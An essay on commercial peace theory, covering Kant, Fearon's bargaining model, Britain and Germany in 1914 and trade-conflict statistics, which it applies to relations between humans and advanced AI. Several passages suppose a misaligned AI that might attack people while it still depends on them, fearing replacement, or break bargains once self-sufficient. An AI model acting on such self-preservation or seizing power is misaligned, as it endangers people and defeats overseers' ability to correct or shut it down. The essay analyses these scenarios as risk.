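# Commercial peace theory and the erosion of economic interdependence between AI and humans

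## What commercial peace theory claims

Commercial peace theory is the claim that trade and mutual economic dependence make war between the trading parties less likely. Political scientists and economists have mostly debated it as a claim about states. Two countries that buy from each other would both lose by breaking off trade, so each has a reason to avoid war that does not depend on liking or trusting the other. This relation, in which each side would lose something it cannot easily replace if dealings ended, is usually called interdependence. Some writers now apply the claim to advanced artificial intelligence. They argue that AI systems would be worse off attacking humanity than trading with it, as long as they gain from human work, purchases, maintenance or data. But AI systems may one day supply all of these things for themselves, and a peace that depends on their need for humans could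 then end.

Montesquieu wrote in Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that two nations that trade become dependent on each other, because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. He limited this claim to nations, adding that where people live by commerce alone, they put a price on everything, even the small kindnesses that humanity requires. Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), thought that the spirit of commerce sooner or later takes hold in every state. Governments will then work to prevent wars without any moral motive, he argued, because money is perhaps the most dependable power they have. He also argued that even a race of devils could organise a state if they were intelligent, because good laws can set selfish inclinations against one another. Kant thought nature's guarantee of peace was too weak to predict the future, but strong enough to make working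 for peace a duty.

Richard Cobden, the British politician who campaigned for free trade in the 1840s, hoped for more than Kant did. In a Manchester speech of January 1846, which Liberty Fund reprints, he compared free trade to gravitation and imagined great armies and navies disappearing, perhaps a thousand years later, once mankind had become one family. In an 1850 speech, he said this prospect had moved him more than any thought of money. Kant's argument carries over to AI more easily because, unlike Cobden's, it doesn't depend on people changing and requires no goodwill on either side. The data on trade and war broadly support both men, though scholars still dispute how much of the link is causal. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026) reports an estimate that doubling the trade between two countries cuts their risk of armed conflict by roughly 30 percent.

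### Why war is a puzzle

Modern versions of the theory start from a puzzle about war, and the standard statement of it is political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive, and both sides know this beforehand, so they would do better to agree at the start on whatever division of territory or power the fighting would produce. Fearon concluded that an explanation of war has to show what stopped the two sides from striking a deal they both preferred, and that showing why fighting looked attractive to one side explains little.

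In *Why We Fight*, the economist Christopher Blattman illustrates the point with two street gangs in Medellín, Colombia. The gangs, Pachelly and El Mesa, both want a district named Bello, worth 100 units. They are evenly matched, and the winner of a war would take everything. But a war would destroy 20 of the 100 units through lost business, so each gang would have an even chance of winning 80. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to each gang. This is its outside option, the value it can secure without a deal. Both gangs would do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than 40. These splits, in which Pachelly gets more than 40 and less than 60, make up the bargaining range.

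Now suppose the police arrest some of El Mesa's leaders, and its chance of winning drops to 20 percent. Fighting is then worth 16 to El Mesa and 64 to Pachelly. El Mesa will have to give up ground, but the two still have no reason to fight, because settling saves them 20 units between them. Their relative strength determines how much each gets, but does not, on its own, determine whether they go to war. An essay from IGCC (2025), a Californian research institute on conflict, makes the same point about states. A likely winner has more bargaining power and should get a better deal, but both sides still gain by settling.

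In Fearon's general form, the prize is worth 1, side A wins with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured against the value of the prize. Any split that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> is then better for both sides than war. The width of this range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so the costs of fighting create the room for a deal. The result needs fairly mild assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, neither side is risk-seeking, and the parties can divide the prize finely or make up the difference with payments.

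The real gangs did settle. Blattman told the podcast 80,000 Hours that their quarrel began over a game of billiards in Bellavista prison, where one side opened fire and both then armed and called up their allies. War would have been bad for business, and Blattman describes the cost of war as a gravitational pull towards peace, an image close to Cobden's. But more powerful gangs also met with both sides and warned them not to fight, because a war would have hurt everyone's drug sales. Peace in Medellín rested partly on a third party that could make fighting even worse for both sides, and no such third party exists between humanity and a powerful AI.

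Fearon found two explanations for war convincing. One is private information. If each gang is sure of victory, each values war at 80, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. They can't resolve this simply by sharing information, because each has a motive to exaggerate its strength. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able and willing to break it. Suppose the two gangs are evenly matched today, but El Mesa knows that its chance of winning will fall to 20 percent by next year. Pachelly will then settle for nothing under 64, which leaves El Mesa with 36 at most, less than the 40 it can expect from fighting today. Pachelly would promise El Mesa 45 to avoid a war now, but nothing will hold it to that promise next year. If Pachelly's strength grew slowly, it could compensate El Mesa along the way. Powell (2006) therefore traces such breakdowns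 to large, rapid shifts in power.

### What trade adds

According to the *New York Journal of Books* review of *Why We Fight*, Blattman puts interdependence first among four things that keep societies peaceful. In the gang example, trade adds to what war destroys. Suppose each gang earns 10 units from business with the other, and this business stops if they fight. A gang at peace now has its share of Bello plus 10. Fighting is still worth 40, so a share of 30 is enough to make peace as good as war. The bargaining range now runs from 30 to 70, which widens it from 20 units to 40. The lost 10 is part of the opportunity cost of war, which is the gains, mainly from trade, that a party gives up by fighting.

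A wider bargaining range does not necessarily make wars rarer, and scholars have long argued over this point. In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) held that trade gains generally cannot deter disputes, because wars break out when one side misjudges how much the other will put up with. If A knows that B earns 10 from trade, A will demand 10 more, and B will be as close to fighting as it was before. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) note a related worry that when trade makes a state more cautious, its enemy may become bolder.

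Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, found a mistake in the numerical example in *Investing in the Peace*. In the example, two states divide 100 units, with even odds if they fight. War costs A 20 and costs B some amount between 0 and 40, which only B knows. A makes one offer, and B accepts it or fights. Without trade, A does best to offer 40, and B refuses one time in four. Suppose instead that each state gains 10 from trade if they stay at peace. A now has its own gain to protect, which gives it a reason not to demand too much. Its best offer is still 40, but B has more to lose and always accepts, so the chance of war falls from a quarter to zero. Gartzke and colleagues had fixed that chance at one half and let A's demands cancel out B's gain, which overlooked A's own interest in peace. In the general version, the costs of war lie between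 0 and 1, and the chance of war without trade is (1 − *c*<sub>A</sub>)/2. With trade it is (1 − *c*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>)/2, or zero if that is negative, where *b*<sub>A</sub> and *b*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' gains from trade.

The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that trade gains can deter war in a game with a single offer, where both sides know the size of the gains and war ends all trade. Real enemies often keep trading, as Gartzke and colleagues point out. The formula also has an uncomfortable implication for one-sided dependence, in which one side would lose much more than the other if dealings ended. If only B gains from trade, war still becomes less likely, but A cuts its offer by half of B's gain, so B gets peace on worse terms.

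### Five mechanisms

When fighting breaks out, the parties lose the profitable trade between them. Each party counts this loss among the costs of war, so it accepts a wider range of deals to avoid fighting.

Credible signals of resolve are costly economic acts, such as cutting off trade or frightening away investors, that show a government is serious. A bluffing government would not accept the losses, so a rival can learn the government's limits before any fighting starts.

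Exporters, investors and workers whose incomes depend on a foreign partner lose from war with it, so they press their own government to keep the peace. A well-organised group can influence policy even when the country as a whole has little at stake.

Conquest yields little where wealth lies in skills, firms and capital that leave or stop working when an army arrives. A state that can buy the goods it wants also has less reason to seize the land that produces them.

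Trade forms habits and institutions, including contract law, courts, standing treaties and familiarity with foreigners. These may continue to restrain both sides after a particular bargain has lost its value.

Scholars disagree about which of these mechanisms matters most. Gartzke and colleagues consider signals most important, and they rank capital markets above trade in goods because the mere threat of violence scares investors. Monteiro and Debs cite an argument that the volume of trade matters less than trade policy and the domestic interests behind it. The idea that conquest yields little goes back at least to Montesquieu, who observed that the richest trader's wealth was invisible and could go anywhere, which forced rulers to govern more wisely. The idea also fits Fearon's model, which measures the costs of war relative to what a side could win, so when the prize is worth little, the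 costs of any war are relatively high.

### Who the parties are when one of them is AI

Peace through trade needs at least two parties, and with AI it is not obvious who they are. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat the AI itself as one of them. They consider systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans of their own. They expect such systems to be misaligned by default, meaning that they pursue goals their makers or the public do not want. People and a misaligned AI would be like two hostile states, each with a motive to disable the other first. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that trade could begin. Whether peace then lasts depends on whether the AI wants anything that people supply, whether it would keep a bargain once it was strong enough to break it, and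 whether it believes people's promises not to switch it off.

The conflict could instead be between the public and the firms and governments that own AI, even if the AI is perfectly obedient. These owners might come to need far fewer workers, taxpayers and customers, and the public would then lose much of its influence over them. The danger in that case is neglect or coercion more than war. Fearon set aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thought them very important in practice. Owners of AI could be in the same position as those leaders. Making AI do what its owners want would remove the threat from a misaligned AI but not the threat from the owners. However, owners live under laws and among other people, and an AI with its own goals might not. Both accounts are also simplified, because Fearon's model gives each side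 a single will, and neither humanity nor "AI" has one.

For now, only the owners are parties in any legal sense. AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. They hold no assets and cannot enforce a contract. Company leaders decide whether to run them, retrain them or turn them off. The systems run on chips that people design and install, electricity from grids that people operate, and money from human customers and investors. People would lose a great deal if the systems stopped, but the systems could not run at all without people. This one-sided dependence favours humans, and it makes the present absence of conflict poor evidence for commercial peace, because war is not an option for an AI that cannot keep itself running.

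### The condition behind trade forgone

The prospect of losing trade keeps the peace only while each side has something the other wants and cannot get more easily alone. In the gang example, this matters a great deal when strength is very unequal. Suppose 100 units are at stake and one gang would win 19 wars out of 20. If a war destroys 20 units, fighting is worth 76 to the stronger gang, so the most the weaker gang can hold in peace is 24. Trade worth 10 to the stronger gang raises that ceiling to 34. Without trade, and with a war that destroys only 1 unit, the ceiling drops to about 6. A peaceful deal exists in every case, but the stronger gang has reason to leave the weaker one a smaller share as trade disappears and war becomes less destructive. A party still gaining such strength also creates a commitment problem, because no promise it makes while it needs the other side will bind it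 afterwards.

An AI might want chips, power and repairs for as long as it exists, but this would give it no reason to deal with people if AI were self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and the machines that sustain them could maintain and multiply themselves without human input. Salib and Goldstein accept that the peace they predict assumes each side has something valuable to offer, and they expect this to stay true for much longer than many commentators do.

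Kant considered a small version of the problem in a footnote. The peoples of the Arctic coast, where no wood grows, depended on driftwood, and he wondered what would happen to them if people upstream learned to use the timber before it reached the sea. He answered that the people living along the Ob, the Yenisei and the Lena would bring the wood north and trade it for animal products from the Arctic waters. That works as long as the people upstream want those products and have no cheaper source of them at home.

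## Britain and Germany in 1914

Britain and Germany went to war in the summer of 1914 even though they still wanted each other's goods. In Kant's example, river peoples and Arctic hunters have reason to keep trading as long as each wants what the other has. Critics of commercial peace theory have treated the First World War as their best counterexample ever since.

### What the two countries stood to lose

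Crammond (1914), in *The Economic Relations of the British and German Empires*, which appeared a few weeks before the war, put the two empires' combined share at 39 percent of international trade and 53 percent of the world's merchant shipping. Foreign trade equalled about 52 percent of national income in Britain and 38 percent in Germany. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu, Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, measured how far each power depended on each of the others, taking the share of a country's foreign trade that it did with one partner in 1913:

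| Pair | First country's dependence on the second | Second country's dependence on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| France and Germany | 11.7% | 7.0% |
| Germany and Russia | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9.3% | 37.0% |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2% | 3.5% |

Germany imported £477 million of goods in 1911 and exported £399 million, according to a ministerial answer in the British Parliament (Hansard, January 1913). Its trade with Britain came to roughly £100 million a year. The two countries also shared a financial system centred on London, where banks financed much of Germany's overseas trade and the Lloyd's market insured many German ships.

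Britain and Germany depended on each other about equally, but not overwhelmingly. Germany accounted for a tenth of Britain's trade, worth about 5 percent of British national income. The loss from ending that trade would have been smaller, because British firms could have found other buyers and suppliers for some of it. Germany had more trade to lose in a war against Britain, France and Russia, which together accounted for almost a third of its trade.

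### What Angell argued

The British journalist Norman Angell, in *The Great Illusion* (1910), argued that conquest could no longer make a nation richer. Modern wealth, he reasoned, rests on credit and contracts, which a conqueror destroys by seizing them. In his example, if a German general looted the Bank of England, depositors would rush to withdraw their money from every British bank, merchants around the world would call in what Germans owed them to save themselves, and German finance would be damaged almost as much as British finance. A conqueror who respected private property would avoid this but gain nothing. When Germany annexed Alsace from France in 1871, the Alsatians kept what they owned, and no individual German became richer.

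The 1933 edition of *The Great Illusion*, which the political scientist Dale Copeland quotes in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996), describes the book as "not a plea for the impossibility of war" but for its futility. Angell added that ignorance of this futility made war extremely likely. People often remember him as predicting, just before 1914, that war could not happen, though he was already answering a version of this charge in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912).

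The war largely confirmed Norman Angell's claim that even the victors would not profit. It killed more than 10 million people and left Britain and France deep in debt to the United States, and Germany paid only a small part of the reparations the victors demanded. His account of credit held up less well. Stock exchanges closed across Europe in 1914 and governments let debtors postpone their payments, yet the fighting went on for four years. Conquest was also sometimes useful, since an invader can exploit a mine more easily than a foreign bank. German firms had helped finance iron mines in the French region of Longwy-Briey, which the German army then occupied and used to strategic advantage.

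Angell's explanation of why wars still happen is harder to test. If leaders fight because they fail to see that war does not pay, any war can be blamed on their ignorance.

### Where the war began

According to Gartzke and Lupu, the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett argue that Europe's economic ties were too weak to prevent a major war, and that trade restrains democracies but Germany was not democratic enough. Other scholars think that governments decide on war for military reasons and give trade little weight. The modest share of national income at stake between Britain and Germany fits both views.

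Gartzke and Lupu reject the idea that interdependence failed in 1914. They point out that the war started between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which had few economic reasons to avoid it. Austria-Hungary's foreign trade was only 16 percent of its national income, the second-lowest share among sixteen European countries. It had also stopped importing Serbian livestock in 1906, in a dispute known as the Pig War, and Serbia had found other buyers.

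The record before 1914 supports commercial peace theory. Britain and France nearly fought over Siam in 1893 and over Fashoda in East Africa in 1898, and France and Germany nearly fought over Morocco in 1905 and 1911. Each time, one side backed down. In the 1911 crisis, French lenders withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, the stock exchange there fell heavily, and German financiers called for calm. The weakness of the German navy also helped avert war. Over the same decades, disputes in the less economically integrated Balkans led to wars in 1876, 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913.

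Germany and Russia had both backed down in earlier Balkan crises and looked weaker for it. To make their threats believable, they tied themselves more closely to their allies, Austria-Hungary and Serbia, whose governments had less to lose. In July 1914 the German foreign minister reasoned that firm support for Austria would keep Russia quiet, while Russian officials thought that firmness would make Austria and Germany relent. Gartzke and Lupu suggest that interdependence made this worse, because each side knew how much the other had to lose and so expected it to give way.

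This account explains how the war began better than it explains why it spread. Russia did 45 percent of its trade with Germany, a larger share than any other great power had with a single partner, and still mobilised first. Germany invaded Belgium, which Gartzke and Lupu count among the highly interdependent states. They concede that they cannot show conclusively that trade kept the earlier peace, and they did not trace what leaders were thinking in each crisis. They do show that one war cannot refute a claim about probabilities, which is better tested with statistical studies of many countries.

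Miscalculation also mattered. German leaders assumed that Britain would stay neutral, partly to protect its commerce, although the historian Marc Trachtenberg disputes the importance of this assumption. If it mattered, Britain's dependence on trade made Germany bolder, which is the danger Monteiro and Debs describe. Many German officials also expected a short war, and they permitted controlled sales of militarily useful goods to enemy states at very high prices. The prospect of losing trade for a few months is a weak deterrent, and it is weaker still if a government expects to keep some of that trade during the war.

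### Germany's fear of Russia

Another explanation is that Germany fought because it expected to be weaker later. The contributors to Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914?*, mostly accept that German leaders wanted to fight before Russia finished rearming in about 1917. Trachtenberg, who wrote the main article, argues that French and Russian leaders reasoned in a similar way. Copeland replies that this parallel is misleading. He argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a limited Austrian attack on Serbia because they saw 1914 as possibly their last good chance, while France and Russia mobilised only because they thought war was days away. The historian Stephen Schuker holds that Germany had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would be hostile, but Robert Jervis considers the German fear reasonable even so.

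Gartzke and Lupu object that Germany was a rising power, which should have made it willing to wait. But a growing country can still expect a larger neighbour to overtake it. It then faces the same commitment problem as the Medellín gang El Mesa, which could hope for at most 36 units next year, compared with 40 from fighting now.

Trade can change this result. Suppose each gang will still earn 10 units from trade with the other next year if they are at peace. Pachelly would then accept a share as low as 54. El Mesa could keep up to 46, plus its own 10 from trade, for a total of 56. It now has a reason to wait, although Pachelly might still demand more. But if El Mesa expects the trade to stop by next year, the most it can hope for falls back to 36, however much the gangs are trading today.

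### The trade a state expects

Copeland's theory of trade expectations generalises this point, starting with a broader measure of dependence than Gartzke and Lupu use. In an example from his 2015 book, states X and Y each produce 100 units without trade. Trade raises Y's output to 110. If X later cuts Y off, Y's output falls to 85, because Y has reorganised its economy around goods it can no longer get. Liberal scholars count the 10 units Y gains from trade, and realists, who stress military rivalry, count the 15 units Y would lose from its original output because it specialised. Copeland adds them together, so Y's dependence is 25. X's output rises to 107 with trade and would fall to 95 if trade were then cut off, so its dependence is 12.

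Next, Y has to judge how likely trade is to continue. If it puts the chance at *q*, its expected output at peace is 85 + 25*q*, which is 110 if trade is certain to last and 85 if it is certain to end. If *q* is below 60 percent, Y would have been better off never trading.

Finally, suppose a war would leave either state with 90 after all its losses. Y then prefers war once it puts the chance of continued trade below one in five, which can happen while trade is at its peak and Y is still producing 110. X has no such motive, because it would have 95 even if trade ended completely. Copeland therefore expects the more dependent state to start the conflict, but only if it expects to lose its trade. A dependent state that is confident of keeping its markets has an unusually strong reason to keep the peace.

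The less dependent state, X, can bring about the war it fears. If X restricts trade to slow Y's growth, Y may seize territory to secure its supplies, which gives X a reason to restrict trade further. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral. A spiral can also start when X or Y intervenes in a third country and alarms the other.

### Did Germany expect its trade to end?

Copeland argues that German leaders had good reason between 1900 and 1914 to think that other powers were preparing to cut Germany off from markets and raw materials, or had already begun to. On his account, they went to war to secure long-term access to both, even though trade was high and domestic groups were pressing them to keep the peace.

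Some of the surrounding evidence fits. Econbrowser's *Trends in German Trade on the Eve of World War I* (2024) reproduces figures from Crammond showing that Britain and its empire, Russia, France and Italy supplied 42.1 percent of German imports in 1900 and 43.7 percent in 1911, while their share of German exports fell from 48.1 to 38.0 percent. Germany therefore relied less on them as buyers but slightly more as suppliers. Crammond observed that Germany had no overseas empire able to trade with it on a large scale. Germany and Russia were also raising tariffs against each other before the war. In September 1914 the German chancellor's office drew up war aims that included the iron ore of Briey and a Central European customs union.

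Other evidence fits less well. Those war aims were drawn up after the fighting started, when governments often want more than they did before. In Britain, Joseph Chamberlain had campaigned since 1903 for tariffs favouring the Empire, but the free-trading Liberals won the elections that followed, and the British market stayed open. Germany's fear of losing trade is also hard to separate from its fear of the Russian army, because both gave it a reason to act soon.

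Richard Maass makes a related criticism of the whole theory in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, a set of reviews of Copeland's book with Copeland's reply. Maass thinks Copeland gives economic causes too much weight relative to military ones, because in Copeland's own account trade matters to leaders for its support of military power. He also asks why X would trade at all if trade strengthens a possible enemy. Copeland answers that trade gives X influence over Y, and that good relations now matter a lot for X's security.

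Patrick Shea, another reviewer, asks why Y couldn't reorganise its economy after a cut-off and return to 100. Copeland replies that Y's rivals would meanwhile have grown to 115, 120 or 130, leaving it weaker than all of them. This is a good answer for a state surrounded by enemies, but it depends on his assumption that leaders care only about security and value the distant future as much as the present.

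The most serious difficulty is knowing what leaders expected. Shea notes that none of the statistical work in the book measures expectations directly. Copeland accepts this and relies on records of what leaders said at the time. Monteiro and Debs, drawing on Jack Snyder's review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2016), object that he does not trace expectations to objective features of the international system. Without that link, a historian who knows that a war broke out may find pessimism in the archives too easily.

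Copeland examined forty periods of great-power conflict between 1790 and 1991. He concluded that his theory explained at least part of what happened in 65 percent of them, compared with 7 percent for the liberal argument that states avoid war to keep the gains from trade. Benjamin Fordham points out that the sample consists of crises, wars and the years before them. It therefore omits long spells of good relations, such as those between Britain and the United States after 1896, where the liberal argument may work best. Copeland included the years before each crisis to see how tension rose and fell as expectations changed, but Fordham notes that this still leaves out rivals who never reached a crisis. Fordham adds that a state weighing its future trade is still weighing the opportunity cost of war. He is right, and this makes Copeland's theory more useful here, because it corrects the commercial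 peace argument without replacing it.

### When either side expects an end

Germany's motives remain in dispute, but Copeland's reasoning does not depend on them. The current volume of trade is a poor guide to the chance of peace if either side expects that trade to end. Expectations of future trade can also encourage cooperation when current trade is low. In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union traded little, but the Soviet government became more cooperative after American leaders signalled that trade would soon grow. Struggles in Congress then damaged hopes for that growth, and Copeland thinks this helped to renew the Cold War.

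People and AI systems could trade heavily for years and still end up in the position Copeland describes for Germany. If people came to believe that AI would soon stop needing them, they would be the dependent side with falling expectations of trade, and would have a motive to act while they could still win. An AI that expected its owners to replace it would have a similar motive while it relied on them, and a known end date could undo cooperation even earlier. A self-sufficient AI would no longer have the fear of being cut off as a reason to attack, but it would also lose the reason for restraint that trade had given it.

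## What a century of trade and conflict data shows

Since about 1980, political scientists and economists have tested commercial peace theory on most pairs of countries in the world. Most find that two countries that trade heavily with each other are less likely to fight. They agree much less about how much of this is due to trade, and some find that trade with the rest of the world makes two countries more likely to fight each other.

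### How researchers count trade and conflict

Each observation is one pair of countries in one year, so France and Germany in 1960 and in 1961 are two separate observations. The conflict data usually come from the Correlates of War project, an academic database that lists "militarized interstate disputes" since 1816 and grades them from 1 to 5. Level 2 is a threat to use force, level 3 is a display of force such as a mobilisation or border violation, level 4 is a use of force such as a blockade, and level 5 is a war with at least 1,000 military deaths.

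States have fought fewer than 100 wars with one another since 1815, too few for reliable estimates, so most researchers study militarized disputes more broadly. In *Make Trade Not War?*, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) found 2,390 disputes of level 3 and above in 536,381 pair-years between 1950 and 2000, a rate of 0.45 percent. Only 453 of these were wars, so "conflict" in this literature mostly means a dispute short of war.

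A regression then estimates how the yearly chance of a dispute changes with trade, holding other influences fixed. The most important of these is distance. Countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart have about a 5 percent chance of a dispute each year, and they also trade more than distant countries, so a comparison that ignored distance would make trade appear to raise the risk of disputes.

Researchers also have to decide how to measure dependence. John Oneal and Bruce Russett divide the trade between two countries by each country's GDP and use the lower figure, because the state with less to lose is freer to start a fight. Katherine Barbieri instead measures the share of a country's foreign trade that is with the partner.

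### Two measures, two answers

In 1996 the *Journal of Peace Research* published two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether economic interdependence promotes peace. *The Liberal Peace* (Oneal, Oneal and colleagues, 1996) covered 1950 to 1985 and supported the classical liberal view that it does. *Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri, 1996) covered 14,341 pair-years between 1870 and 1938, with 270 disputes and 14 wars. Pairs of countries with low to moderate interdependence had fewer disputes, but those with extensive interdependence had more, and the most interdependent pairs had the highest risk whether their dependence was balanced or one-sided. The study found no effect of trade on wars, although a modest effect would be hard to detect with only 14 of them. Barbieri's book *The Liberal Illusion* (2002) again linked interdependence to more conflict.

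Oneal and Russett repeatedly found the reverse. *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997) found that trade reduced conflict during the Cold War, and *The Kantian Peace* (1999) extended the result back to 1885. *Causes of Peace* (2001) reports that the yearly chance of a dispute is 43 percent lower than for a typical pair of states if both depend on their mutual trade, 33 percent lower if the less democratic state has a higher level of democracy, and 24 percent lower if the two belong to many of the same international organisations.

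Since the two sides now had half a century in common, the choice of period could not explain the disagreement. Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, traced it to the two measures. A country's trade with a partner as a share of GDP equals the partner's share of its trade multiplied by its openness, meaning its total trade as a share of GDP. The figures for 1913 show how far the two measures can diverge:

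| Country and partner | Partner's share of its trade | Its trade as a share of national income | Trade with partner as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, with Germany | 10.0% | 52% | 5.2% |
| Germany, with Britain | 11.8% | 38% | 4.5% |
| Austria-Hungary, with Germany | 37.0% | 16% | 5.9% |

By Barbieri's measure, a partner's share of a country's total trade, Austria-Hungary depended on Germany more than three times as much as Britain did. By Oneal and Russett's measure, trade with the partner relative to GDP, the two were almost equally dependent, because Austria-Hungary traded so little overall. A high trade share is often a sign of a closed economy. When Gartzke and Li tested both measures on the same kind of data, trade share raised the chance of a dispute, while trade relative to GDP lowered it.

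Oneal and Russett's measure is closer to the opportunity cost of war, since it compares the trade at stake with a country's income. But it doesn't account for how hard the partner would be to replace. Two countries might each spend 5 percent of their income on imports from a neighbour, one on wine and the other on its only supply of fuel, and the measure would rate them as equally dependent.

The results also depend on which pairs of countries are studied. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Russett and Oneal (1999) first copied their critics' methods and found no link between trade and peace among all pairs. They found one when they kept only neighbours and pairs that included a major power, where most disputes occur, and it grew stronger as they brought back their own measures.

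The historical record also has gaps. *The Kantian Peace* has trade figures for only 61 percent of pairs in the decades before 1939, some of them interpolated, and it leaves out most of the pairs that fought in Korea and Vietnam. The paper argues that these omissions bias the results against its conclusion, because many of the missing enemies did not trade. It also found that the world's average level of trade did not predict peace between 1885 and 1939, mainly because trade was higher on the eve of the First World War than between the wars.

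### Does trade bring peace, or peace bring trade?

Merchants avoid places where they expect fighting, so peace could increase trade even if trade did not prevent conflict. In 1998 Nathaniel Beck and colleagues controlled for the number of years since each pair of countries last had a dispute, and the effect of trade disappeared. Oneal and Russett replied that trade recovers gradually after a dispute, so the count of peaceful years includes part of the effect of trade. In *Causes of Peace*, which covered nearly 10,000 pairs between 1885 and 1992, they found that past trade helped predict disputes even after accounting for past disputes. This was especially true of disputes in which soldiers died.

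In a 2004 paper, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated the effects of trade and conflict on each other together and found that conflict reduces trade, but trade does not reduce conflict. They came to a similar view after re-examining how such models treat distance and country size, according to *For better trade, give peace a chance* (2010). Yet Soo Yeon Kim had also used simultaneous equations, for 1950 to 1985, and found that trade affects conflict more than conflict affects trade. Estimating both effects at once requires assumptions about what influences trade but not conflict, and the results depend on those assumptions.

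Trade can deter fighting only if fighting interrupts trade, so the theory depends on how much trade a dispute destroys. Russett and Oneal put the fall at just 8 percent. Martin and colleagues found 22 percent with a standard trade model and more than 35 percent after adjusting for each country's access to other suppliers, and they estimated that trade takes about 17 years to return to normal. Even the larger figures leave most of the trade intact. A government that expects to lose a third of its trade with the enemy in a brief clash has less reason for restraint than one in Polachek and Xiang's game, where war ends all trade.

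In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke argued that economic development, free markets and similar foreign-policy interests all make disputes less likely, and that together they account for the peace usually credited to democracy. If he is right, part of the effect that the regressions attribute to trade may come from other features of economies that trade a lot.

### When a partner becomes replaceable

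Martin and colleagues build on Fearon's point that private information can cause wars. In their model, the chance that a quarrel turns into fighting is 1 − (*L*/*V*)², where *V* measures how uncertain the two sides are about each other and *L* is the loss that war would cause:

*L* = *σλ*/(*σ* − 1) + *τ*<sub>b</sub>*b* − [*λ*/(*σ* − 1) − *τ*<sub>m</sub>]*m*

Here *b* is the share of income a country spends on imports from its opponent, and *m* is the share it spends on imports from everyone else. War destroys a fraction *λ* of each economy and raises the cost of trading with the enemy by *τ*<sub>b</sub> and with others by *τ*<sub>m</sub>. The parameter *σ* measures how easily buyers switch between goods, and typical estimates put it near 8.

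Suppose war destroys a tenth of each economy and makes trade with the enemy 30 percent more costly but does not affect other trade. If *b* is 5 percent, *m* is 20 percent and *V* is 0.2, the chance of escalation is 60 percent. Doubling the two countries' trade with each other lowers it to 50 percent. Doubling their trade with everyone else raises it to about 62 percent, because a country that buys more from third parties suffers less when war damages its own economy and its enemy's. In a world of only two blocs, cheaper trade would always make war less likely, because neither bloc could turn to a third party.

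The data for 1950 to 2000 partly supported the theory. Martin and colleagues used trade figures from four years earlier to limit the effect of conflict on the trade data. They estimated that countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart had a 4.46 percent yearly chance of a dispute in 2000. Returning their trade with each other to its 1970 level would have raised this to 4.81 percent. Returning their trade with everyone else to its 1970 level would have lowered it to 3.41 percent. Both changes together would have lowered it to 3.67 percent, so by this estimate thirty years of globalisation made disputes between close neighbours about a fifth more likely. The effects were tiny for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart.

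These results are less secure than the model. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, the pacifying effect of the pair's own trade disappeared, while the harmful effect of trade with other countries remained. They attribute the disappearance to poor trade records for countries in conflict. Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun studied the same half-century with 243,225 pair-years and found, by contrast, that trade with the rest of the world also promotes peace, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019). Schneider's *Economics and Conflict* (2010), a review article since updated, cites a later re-examination of both studies, which found that the results depend heavily on the regression specification.

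Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, could not reproduce the main result for 1976 to 2014 with the same four-year delay, though the expected pattern appeared when he used trade and disputes from the same year. He also reported faulty values in one of the variables that Martin and colleagues used to separate cause from effect. In his own estimates, doubling the trade between two democracies lowers the yearly chance of a dispute by at most 0.05 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the average risk in his data. He found no effect between two authoritarian states.

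### Air routes as a natural experiment

A good way to test whether trade causes peace is to find a change in trade that had nothing to do with politics. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of air transport, with data on pairs of countries worldwide from 1962 to 2014. Long-range jets and dedicated freighters made trade cheaper, but much more for some pairs than others. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is 14,000 kilometres through the Suez Canal, while the direct air route is under 3,000 kilometres. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aircraft made little difference to trade between them. If trade promotes peace, relations should have improved more for pairs like Lithuania and Iraq.

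This comparison found a lower risk of conflict and is the source of the 30 percent estimate in the CSIS article, which Christopher Meissner, one of the paper's four authors, co-wrote. A 30 percent reduction would lower the average risk in Martin and colleagues' data from 0.45 to about 0.32 percent a year. The conflicts that still occurred were less intense, and governments were less likely to regard each other as strategic rivals. The effect was largest in East and Southeast Asia, especially for China, South Korea, Thailand, Myanmar and the Philippines.

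The four economists repeated the test with a separate event. In 1985 the Soviet Union opened its airspace, which abruptly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia, and trade between the affected countries rose. Soderlund also studied this change and found that the average flight became 3.9 hours shorter, which raised trade as much as a tariff cut of 9.1 percent. Most of the increase came within three years.

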